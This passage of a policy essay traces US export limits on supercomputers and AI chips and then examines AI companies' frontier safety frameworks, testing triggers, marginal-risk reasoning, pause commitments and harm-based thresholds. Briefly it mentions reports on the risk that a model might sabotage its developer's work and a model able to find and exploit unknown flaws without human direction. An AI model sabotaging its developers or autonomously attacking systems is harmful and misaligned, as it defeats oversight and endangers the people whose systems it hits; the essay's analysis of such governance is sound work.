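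However, nobody would check the code of smaller runs, so researchers could use them to test new ideas. Some ideas would look unimpressive at that scale, since an idea's advantage can grow in larger runs, as the Transformer's did. Others could still spread as a few pages of text. The ban would probably slow progress considerably without stopping it, so the treaty would still need a way to lower the cap.

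Aguirre's plan has no comparable research ban. He presents the cap as a way to gain time, and accepts that better algorithms may require lowering it or eventually make compute largely irrelevant. He also accepts that faster hardware will bring smaller and smaller clusters under the rules.

### Lifting the cap without a jump

A cap can also cause problems when it ends, because training could then scale up suddenly. Suppose governments hold the cap constant for two years while companies keep buying chips and improving their methods. If the largest possible run grows fivefold a year and efficiency improves threefold a year, the first run after the cap ends could use 25 times as much compute, 9 times as efficiently. That is equivalent to a 225-fold increase in compute with the old methods.

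Scher and colleagues also discuss the danger that a country could leave the treaty and use its existing chips to build superintelligence before others could react. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might lengthen that attempt by a decade or more. They decided against proposing this because it would stop people from using today's AI, and they hope that close monitoring and a credible threat of enforcement will be enough.

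The proposed treaty has no end date. The proposal is to lift the restrictions only after researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Other possible conditions include strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to continue development. A single supervised project could increase compute in small steps, while competing companies would have a strong incentive to make the full increase at once.

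Another way to avoid the jump is to raise the cap a little every day on a published schedule. In one version, the thresholds for inspection and prohibition would both rise, and an international board of experts could vote to lower them after a discovery that made training more efficient. The 2023 letter endorsed something similar when it quoted OpenAI's suggestion that leading developers might agree to limit how fast their training compute grows.

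The schedule allows capability to grow, so it suits governments that think society can adapt to stronger AI if it arrives slowly. It still requires them to measure efficiency. If the cap doubled each year while efficiency improved threefold, the largest legal run would become six times as effective each year. To hold that growth to twofold, the board would have to lower the cap by a third each year instead of doubling it.

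## Export limits on supercomputers and AI chips

No government has yet enforced a cap on training compute, but the United States has limited exports of powerful computers since the Cold War. Its officials have had to revise the limits repeatedly as hardware improved. The limits apply to machines and chips, so they are based on speed, not training compute.

In the 1990s, US export controls rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), an estimate of a whole computer's peak speed. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2003) reports that in 1992 the Commerce Department required a licence to export any computer above 195 MTOPS. By 2001 most new desktop computers ran at 2,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, so the 1992 limit would have treated them as supercomputers.

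From 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Sales to close allies needed no licence, while sales to countries such as Iran and North Korea were practically banned. The most important limit was for tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Israel.

| Date | Fastest computer a civilian buyer in China or Russia could get without a licence, in MTOPS | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | |
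| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 times |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 times |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 times |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |

Military buyers had a lower limit, 2,000 MTOPS in 1996, until officials merged the two limits in August 2000. Over the decade the limit rose nearly a thousandfold. Most of the revisions came in the last two and a half years, when it rose from 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, doubling about every six months.

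### What a buyer could get anyway

Officials mostly set these limits based on which computers had become too common to control. The 1996 figures came from a Stanford University study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments. The study concluded that American computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already available worldwide, and that machines of 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997. It argued that buyers replace computers after a couple of years, and by then the manufacturer no longer knows where the old ones go.

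The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits the government for Congress, objected in *Export Controls* (1998) that the study offered no data to show that the machines were uncontrollable. The study's estimates of the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult ranged from 200 to several thousand. GAO's own survey found that subsidiaries of American companies dominated foreign markets and that Japan, Germany and Britain had similar export controls. Countries like China could not easily buy a computer above 2,000 MTOPS from anyone else without restrictions.

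The availability argument is partly circular, because the computers spreading around the world were largely American and spread because the United States sold them. After the 1996 change, the number of export licences for computers fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in 1997. Exporters now had to judge for themselves whether a Chinese or Russian customer was civilian, and 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

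By 2000 the method had become quite mechanical. The administration had promised to review the limits every six months. In August, officials set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS because computer makers expected an eight-processor machine with a speed of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), the rule that put this limit into effect, describes it as a "realistic and enforceable control level". Five months after the August announcement, the President raised the limit to 85,000 MTOPS, about triple the previous level. The Bureau's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) put the increase into effect and again cited rapid technological advances.

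Even the limit of 28,000 MTOPS was out of date when officials chose it, because buyers could link ordinary computers into a cluster that worked on one problem. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that people had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts anyone could buy. A licence rule for single machines could not stop this. Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, warned that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security".

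The limit still had some value despite clusters. Experts at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told the auditors that running a cluster was harder than building one, because without a vendor's software people had to schedule and move the work by hand. The State Department later argued that clusters had made high-performance computers impossible to control. A Defense Department analysis from October 2001, however, found that a cluster was not equivalent to a single powerful machine. The government raised the limit without settling this disagreement.

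### The server that nobody had shipped

The largest mistake came in January 2002, when President Bush announced an increase in the limit to 190,000 MTOPS, which Bureau of Export Administration (2002) put into effect in March. A computer industry coalition had asked for a change the previous August. The administration justified the increase by saying that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002.

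GAO checked this with the ten companies the President's report named (*Export Controls*, 2002). By May, only Unisys was producing such a server. Several of the others had no plans to make one, because there was no software for it and little demand. A market research firm found that no company had shipped one in the first quarter of the year. Defense officials had relied on industry representatives, who told them that these servers would soon sell in large numbers.

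The same officials said that the administration had based the number on the market and on what it thought it could control, not on the computers' military uses. A 1997 law required the President to address those uses and their effect on national security whenever he raised the limit. The auditors repeatedly found that he had not done so adequately. The President's report on the August 2000 increase covered 22 military applications, although the study it relied on listed 172 that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS.

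In 2001 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the American weapons laboratories, gave a rough figure based on harm. It concluded that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's weapon designers. The export limit of 190,000 MTOPS was 19 times that figure. If Chinese designers could already reach such speeds with clusters, holding the limit at 10,000 might have achieved little, but the Bush administration didn't do the analysis needed to support this argument.

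When countries share an export limit, one country's early increase puts pressure on the others to follow. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinated exports of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses, still had its limit at 28,000 MTOPS. For a while, American companies could therefore sell computers that their foreign competitors needed a licence to sell, and the European Union complained. The group revised its list in December 2002, and a year later the United States raised its general control level from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS to match, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

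### A new measure in 2006

By then MTOPS itself was becoming an unreliable measure. It depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and did not account for how fast a computer could fetch data from memory or pass it between processors. It also counted the short, simple operations that cheap chips had started doing in large numbers for video and sound, so it could overstate those chips' scientific usefulness by a factor of two. A group of cheap processors could score as high as a specially built supercomputer that was far better at tasks such as simulating a weapon.

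Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, which counts only 64-bit arithmetic, the high-precision kind that scientific work needs:

APP = 0.9 × V + 0.3 × S

V is the combined speed of a computer's vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and S is the combined speed of all its other processors, both in trillions of operations per second. The government set the limit at 0.75. A vector supercomputer reached that limit at about 0.83 trillion operations per second, while a computer built from ordinary processors reached it only at 2.5 trillion. Officials stopped trying to control common hardware so that they could concentrate on specialized machines.

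Regulators chose the 0.75 limit partly based on what was already available in China, and the notice cites as evidence the Chinese clusters on the Top500, a public ranking of the world's fastest computers. They set the limit for computer technology and software at 0.04 because chip makers expected to be producing a processor rated at 0.0384 by the end of 2007.

GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the agencies hadn't documented how they derived the 0.75 threshold from this evidence. Owners report their own results to the Top500, and GAO could not confirm that anyone in government had verified them. The Commerce Department replied that the ranking's organisers spot-check entries and that the ranking's figures agreed with Defense Department tests. Since 2002, Commerce had attached extensive conditions to the export of 29 computers,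 28 of which would no longer need a licence under the new threshold.

One category in the controls on countries that support terrorism still had a limit of 6 MTOPS at the time of the conversion, because nobody had revised it. The limit was roughly the speed of an Intel 386, a processor from 1985. The bureau converted it to 0.00001 on the new scale.

### Chips built to fit

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department set limits for individual AI chips sold to China. A chip needed a licence if it had a performance score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score, which the department later named total processing performance, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Officials based both limits on Nvidia's A100, which had been on sale since 2020. The A100 does 312 trillion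 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 312 × 16, or 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

The condition about links made technical sense because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow links leave those chips idle. But the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by weakening one feature. Within weeks it offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, a similar version of the much faster H100, followed in 2023.

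| Chip | Total processing performance | Links to other chips, gigabytes per second | Performance density | Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | 3.35 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | 4.8 |

The H800's processing performance was more than three times the threshold at which the rule was supposed to apply. Chinese developers could make up for much of what the chip lacked with clever engineering. MeriTalk reports on a January 2026 letter about DeepSeek from John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China. Citing documents his committee had received, he wrote that DeepSeek reached "frontier AI capabilities" on H800s by adapting its algorithms and software to the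 hardware, with extensive technical help from Nvidia. Moolenaar was arguing for tighter controls, and outsiders can't check the documents from the letter alone, but DeepSeek itself had said it trained its V3 model on H800s.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the condition about links, so the controls covered any chip that scored 4,800 or more, including the A800 and H800. To stop companies from splitting one large chip into several small ones, the department added a measure called performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The controls also covered chips that scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

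Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, 1.3% below the limit of 2,400. Its density was 2.9, just under the threshold of 3.2. Nvidia had cut the chip's processing performance to about 15% of the H100's, but restored its links to full speed because the rule no longer covered links between chips. It also gave the H20 more memory bandwidth than the H100. This helps when a model writes a long answer, because the chip spends much of that time fetching the model's weights from memory, though bandwidth matters little for some other work. The H20 was therefore very good at running large models, even though it was poor value for training them.

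These chips are a clear case of Goodhart's law. In 1998 officials worried that buyers would purchase computers below the MTOPS limit and secretly upgrade them, but auditors found no evidence that countries of concern had done so in violation of the rules. With AI chips, the seller openly and legally adjusted the product before the sale. Designing chips to fit the limit didn't always defeat the limit's purpose. The H800 lacked little that a determined developer needed, but the H20 lacked most of the H100's processing performance. The 2023 rule therefore did restrict training, though it still allowed sales of chips useful for running models, just as that use was becoming more important.

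### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or the speed of its links, the features Nvidia had kept. The government had taken a year to respond to the A800 and about a year and a half to respond to the H20.

This control lasted three months. In July Nvidia said it had assurances that the government would grant the licences. The Hill's *Top Republican on House China panel questions reversal of Nvidia chip curbs* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a deal with China over rare earths and stressed that China was getting only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip.

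In December President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell the H200 as well. Nellis, reporting for Reuters, called this a marked break with the policy of both the Biden administration and Trump's first administration. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's processing performance, and American companies were still using it.

The Commerce Department wrote the decision into its rules in January 2026. It had previously presumed that it would refuse a licence for such a chip, but it would now decide case by case if the chip scored below 21,000 and had less than 6.5 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The H200 is well within both limits. AMD's competing MI325X also qualifies, with a score of about 20,900, but Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000, does not. Officials had again set a limit just above a product that a company wanted to sell. They also limited volume, so a company can ship to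 China at most half as much of a given chip as it ships to American customers.

### Measuring from China's best chip

A limit described as the fourth-best American chip rises whenever American companies release a better one, even if China's own chips haven't improved. Moolenaar objected to this in July 2025, arguing in a letter quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining US AI Advantage in Nvidia China Review* that officials should compare the H20 with the chips available in quantity in China, not with those on the American market.

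His letter of 25 August, House Select Committee on China (2025), turned this into a proposal for a "rolling technical threshold". American companies could sell China chips that are at most marginally better than the best chip it makes itself on a commercial scale. The proposal can be written as

x ≤ (1 + m) × c(t)

Here x is a chip's value on some measure, c(t) is the value for China's best mass-produced chip at time t, and m is the permitted margin. Moolenaar's four measures are processing performance, performance density, link speed and memory bandwidth. Intelligence agencies would assess China's chips each year, with at least medium confidence, and the Commerce Department would use those assessments to set the limits. He would apply the same limits to Chinese customers who rent American chips through the cloud.

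He gives no figure for m and doesn't specify whether a chip has to pass on every measure. Published estimates for Huawei's Ascend 910C, his example of China's leading chip, imply a processing score of about 12,500 and memory bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes per second. With m at 10%, the limits would be 13,750 and about 3.5. The H20 would be far below the processing limit but above the bandwidth limit, so it would fail if a chip had to pass on every measure. The H200 would exceed both limits.

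Officials would also have to decide whether the 910C, Huawei's flagship chip, counts as Chinese. In a letter quoted in House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2025), the chairman cites evidence that the chip was made in Taiwan and South Korea. If that evidence is right, c(t) should come from a weaker chip, and the limits would be lower.

He argues that selling chips slightly better than China's own keeps Chinese developers dependent on American hardware and software without giving them a big advance. American companies would keep market share and influence over software, he said in a speech reported in Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA’s AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025). But a chip that is barely better than a domestic one may not keep anyone dependent for long.

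One objection is that a rival's progress would loosen the control. If Huawei doubled the performance of its best chip, American companies could sell China chips twice as good as before, and those chips would be no less useful to China's military. The reply, which officials also made in the 1990s, is that refusing to sell something achieves little when the buyer can make it at home. The Commerce Department applied similar reasoning in its short-lived rule on exporting model weights, which exempted closed models weaker than the best open model.

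This defence is stronger for the quality of chips than for their quantity. Moolenaar cites a Commerce Department projection that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while American companies were deploying around 14 million AI chips. A country that can make only a small number of good chips would still gain a great deal from buying a million equally good ones.

He therefore adds a second limit, which would keep China's total computing power, including what it makes itself, to 10% of America's. If all chips were equal and only that year's counted, the limit would be 1.4 million chips. That would leave room for 1.2 million imports, six times Huawei's projected output. Better Chinese chips would let American companies sell China better chips under the first limit, but under the second, each additional chip China made would reduce the number it could import. The second limit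 would still rise with America's computing power, so China could acquire more every year without exceeding it.

The supercomputer record suggests that measuring c(t) would be the hard part. American chip companies would have a reason to exaggerate how good Chinese chips are, just as computer makers in 2001 had a reason to promise officials that large numbers of Itanium servers were coming. A yearly intelligence assessment is a sensible safeguard against that. The 2002 regulations already allowed the Commerce Department to do its own study of what foreign suppliers could provide, but senior officials told GAO that they lacked the resources to do it.

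## Company safety tests and the models they are compared with

Moolenaar's proposal would judge an American chip by what Chinese buyers could get without it. AI companies sometimes judge their own models in a similar way, by how much danger a new model adds beyond that of models already available. They explain such decisions in safety frameworks, which are voluntary policies that list dangerous abilities and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies agreed to set thresholds of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks that twelve of them had published by then.

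Most of these companies use capability thresholds, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes as a compromise between compute thresholds and direct estimates of risk. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI treats a capability as relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

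The leading companies define their thresholds quite differently. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the wording for cyberattacks.

| Company and level | When a model crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | It helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| OpenAI, High | It "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" |
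| OpenAI, Critical | It finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on protected targets from a general instruction |
| Anthropic | No threshold since February 2026; the earlier policy called it "not clear at present" |

None of these definitions contains a number. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and Stelling and colleagues found that they often relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable". The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. These scores measure written commitments, so a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework requires.

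### Testing again after a jump in effective compute

A company has to decide when a new model differs enough from the last one it tested to need a full set of tests. Early frameworks answered this with effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

A model trained with three times as much compute, using methods three times as efficient, has nine times the effective compute. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required comprehensive tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. OpenAI's first framework used a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's used a sixfold increase.

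Unlike a fixed FLOP threshold, this trigger doesn't go out of date, because each tested model becomes the starting point for the next comparison. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and a fourfold increase takes about six months.

Efficiency is hard to measure, so a company estimating its own progress has a lot of discretion. Suppose a company trains a model with twice the compute of one it tested six months earlier. If efficiency improves threefold a year, effective compute has risen about 3.5 times, and no test is due. If efficiency improves 16-fold a year, which is MIRI's median estimate, effective compute has risen eightfold and the test is overdue.

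Anthropic's first policy also called for a sixfold buffer between the level that would trigger an alarm in tests and the dangerous level. With tests at every fourfold increase, a model that narrowly passed one test should have reached the next before becoming dangerous. But Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its tests in one area were not designed to establish this buffer, because it could not predict capabilities that precisely. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests did not use basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. In 2024 it dropped the fixed buffer and raised the maximum time between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

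The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* no longer has an effective-compute trigger. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. It has 30 days to do the same for internal models that pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic still compares new models with its own earlier ones, but the policy doesn't give a number for "significantly". OpenAI's 2025 framework ties testing to whether a system could plausibly reach a threshold.

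### Risk compared with what others offer

When a company decides what safeguards a model needs, it can also compare the model with its rivals' models. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that in April 2025 OpenAI said it might "adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the rival had released such a system, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

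Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as the argument that its systems' risks are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If it relies on this argument while industry-wide risk is high, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total.

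The argument for judging a model by its marginal risk resembles the argument for looser export limits. Withholding a capability prevents little harm if others already offer it. If one company refuses a user, that person can go to another company, while the first company's legitimate users lose a useful tool. This is a good argument when the alternative is an equally capable open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. It is weaker when the alternative is a rival's hosted model, because the rival could add safeguards at any time.

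Marginal accounting can also leave nobody responsible for the harm. Suppose cyberattacks cause $100 million of damage a year without AI and $160 million once attackers have one capable model, and that more models of the same kind add no further damage. If three companies each offer such a model, each can truthfully claim that withdrawing its own would prevent no damage. Together, the three models add $60 million of damage a year. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken collectively over time.

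### How small increases compound

Standards can weaken even if every company follows the same modest rule. If each release may be riskier than the last by a fraction a, the risk after n releases is

R_n = R_0 × (1 + a)^n

If each release may be 10% riskier than the riskiest model already available (a = 10%), the risk after ten releases can reach 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times the original, even though nobody approved an increase of 160%. After twenty releases it can reach 6.7 times the original. Five companies that each release two models a year could take the first ten steps in a year.

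A fixed baseline prevents this. If every release had to stay within 10% of the original model's risk, the tenth release would have the same limit as the first. Some company thresholds already have a fixed baseline. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold compares a model's help with what attackers could do without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical or biological weapons depends on whether a model could replace scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need, and a footnote sets the comparison in a world with "only … the best AI models as of 2023". Later models from competitors don't make either threshold harder to cross.

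Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code lets a signatory do less testing on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a specific reference model. The reference model must either predate the Code's safety chapter or have passed a full risk assessment. The signatory must also know it in detail, so it will usually be one of the company's own models. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error, and must not create materially different ways of causing harm.

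This limits the drift, because a model that qualified only by comparison has not had the full assessment needed to become a reference. A small margin could still compound if companies kept choosing newer references, but each new reference would first have to pass its own assessment. Quick benchmarks might also miss a new ability that makes an apparently similar model more dangerous.

### A pause that depends on the company's lead

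Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required it to pause training "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Neither statement depended on what competitors were doing.

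In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced this with commitments that depend on the company's competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, broadly those that could automate or greatly accelerate AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment to delay lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

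A second commitment applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay.

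Nothing in the policy would require a delay in what may be the most likely case, a close race in which Anthropic cannot be sure that its competitors are careful. Anthropic also gives no figure for a "significant lead", so an outsider cannot tell whether two months would count. A later version of the policy makes clear that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances, but the company could already do so.

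Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It says this situation has not yet arisen. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions already allowed the company to revise its commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He says Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing alone, and he takes much of the responsibility for the change himself.

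The argument is plausible, but it depends on Anthropic being much safer than whoever would take its place. Several companies could also make the same argument about each other, and if each believes it is the careful one, none of them pauses.

Companies have nevertheless slowed down in 2026. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anthropic delayed pre-training new advanced models by six weeks, and said it made this decision independently of any security incidents. These decisions show that a company can pause without a clear lead or a binding rule, but they are weak evidence of what it would do if the delay were long enough to lose the race.

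### When tests stop giving a clear answer

All these comparisons depend on tests that still distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. Written biology questions were an early choice because they are easy to repeat, but the best models now score so high on many of them that a good score is little evidence of what a person could do with the model's help. Cyber tests have had a similar problem, and Anterola and colleagues excluded one widely used set of security exercises because leading models had reached about 93%.

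Companies then turned to trials with people, which are slower and more expensive. In Anthropic's expert trials, the group using Claude Opus 4 did 1.82 times as well as the group without it. The ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just under the threshold of 2. Anthropic then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, to be somewhat less helpful than Opus 4.5. All of these results come from small samples, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to separate a safe model from a dangerous one, and the lower result for Opus 4.6 may be noise.

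Attack simulations show how noisy results from a small sample can be. Anterola and colleagues report results from a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. The 95% confidence intervals for their success rates overlap considerably, running from about 3% to 56% for GPT-5.5 and from about 26% to 88% for Mythos Preview. In an earlier evaluation, Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

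The result also depends on how much computation the tester allows. In the same simulation, performance improved by up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. A company could accurately report that its model failed at the smaller budget, even though an attacker with a larger one might succeed.

### Treating a model as dangerous without proof

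When a test cannot rule out a danger, a company can classify the model as if it had crossed the threshold, which is called precautionary classification. Anthropic moved towards this in October 2024, when it began requiring an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold, so an ambiguous result counts against the model. In May 2025, it applied its stronger AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them.

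In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but acknowledged that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Its assessments were also more subjective than it wanted. So although it left the model's classification unchanged, it met some of the requirements of a higher one by publishing a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. It had promised such a report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

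On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from tests and expert assessments of its model Astra that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day. After further tests, it announced on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold, a classification it had never given a model before. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, with no human directing the individual steps.

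Caution turned out to be right in this case, and it gave OpenAI time to prepare. However, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds a considerable computing overhead of about 20%. Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has a threshold equivalent to OpenAI's Critical level, so a model with Astra's abilities would not have crossed one at either company.

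Precautionary classification also becomes less informative as companies use it more. If every new model gets the strictest label because no test can clear it, the label no longer helps decide which models need extra attention. Companies still need better tests or a different way to set the threshold.

### Working back from harm

Koessler and colleagues proposed a method for setting capability thresholds in 2024. A company would first decide how much expected harm was acceptable, then use risk models to estimate which capabilities would push expected harm past that limit, and set its thresholds accordingly. The risk estimates would inform the thresholds but would not decide releases on their own.

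Anterola and colleagues applied this approach to misuse. For each way of causing harm, they calculate

E = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average damage from a success. The added risk from AI is E with the model minus E without it, summed over all the ways of causing harm. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The total damage is $20 million. If a model doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the total becomes $60 million, so the model adds $40 million.

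They then multiply the added harm by a factor for how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the company's servers and lower for restricted access. It can be higher for open weights, because people can copy the model and remove its safeguards. If restricted access cut exposure to a tenth, the model in the example would add $4 million in harm. The same model could therefore be acceptable for a few vetted customers but not for the public.

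There is enough evidence on cybercrime for a rough calculation. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of $500 billion in worldwide damage a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion) and use the $1 billion in California's definition of catastrophic risk as a benchmark. By their central estimate, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to stay below that benchmark. This implies that public access adds about $67 billion of harm a year.

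They say they chose most of the inputs themselves for illustration. The benchmark is also only roughly comparable, because California's figure is for a single incident and theirs is a yearly total. Their finding that damage from public access would exceed $1 billion holds across the full range of damage estimates, but the 1.5% figure depends heavily on the inputs.

They propose a minimum threshold, or floor, at the point where a model can complete the whole 32-step attack at a fixed budget of 100 million tokens. To avoid relying on one lucky run, they would apply the safeguards only if the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate was above zero. With the method they specify, however, a single success in ten attempts meets this condition, because it puts the lower end at about 0.25%. Whether a model reaches the threshold therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts.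 A model with a true success rate of 5% has about a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty.

Anterola and colleagues justify the floor on the grounds that no model before 2026 had completed the attack, so they say it would stand even if the damage figures changed. It is therefore another threshold based on frontier performance, not on the harm calculation, although the chosen ability is plainly relevant to harm. Unlike a rank among current models, it does not change when better models appear.

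The evidence on biological weapons was too thin to support any number for a comparable floor. Cyberattacks happen constantly, which provides data on attempts and losses, and researchers can safely repeat a simulated attack. Catastrophic biological attacks are so rare that the number of attempts, the chance of success and the likely damage are all very uncertain. Small trials of how much a model helps people with written work do not resolve these uncertainties. The method still helped identify which evidence is missing, but for now companies have to rely on expert judgement and precaution.

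### The incentive to test weakly

A company that finds a dangerous capability may have to pay for stronger safeguards, delay a release or restrict its customers, but it can go ahead if its tests miss the capability. A developer that runs its own tests also decides how thorough they are, so it has a financial reason to stop early or to read an ambiguous result favourably. Even an honest developer may stop early, because thorough testing is slow and expensive.

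GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that crossing a higher threshold under Anthropic's old policy could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare it. Anthropic gave this incentive as one reason for rewriting the policy in 2026. The new policy weakens the incentive by attaching fewer automatic consequences to a declaration. But an honest declaration also does less to protect the public if it doesn't lead to such safeguards or a pause.

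California's law creates a related incentive for companies to write vague frameworks, which are harder to break. It fines a developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, but does not penalise it for missing a minimum standard shared by all companies. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards do not state how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

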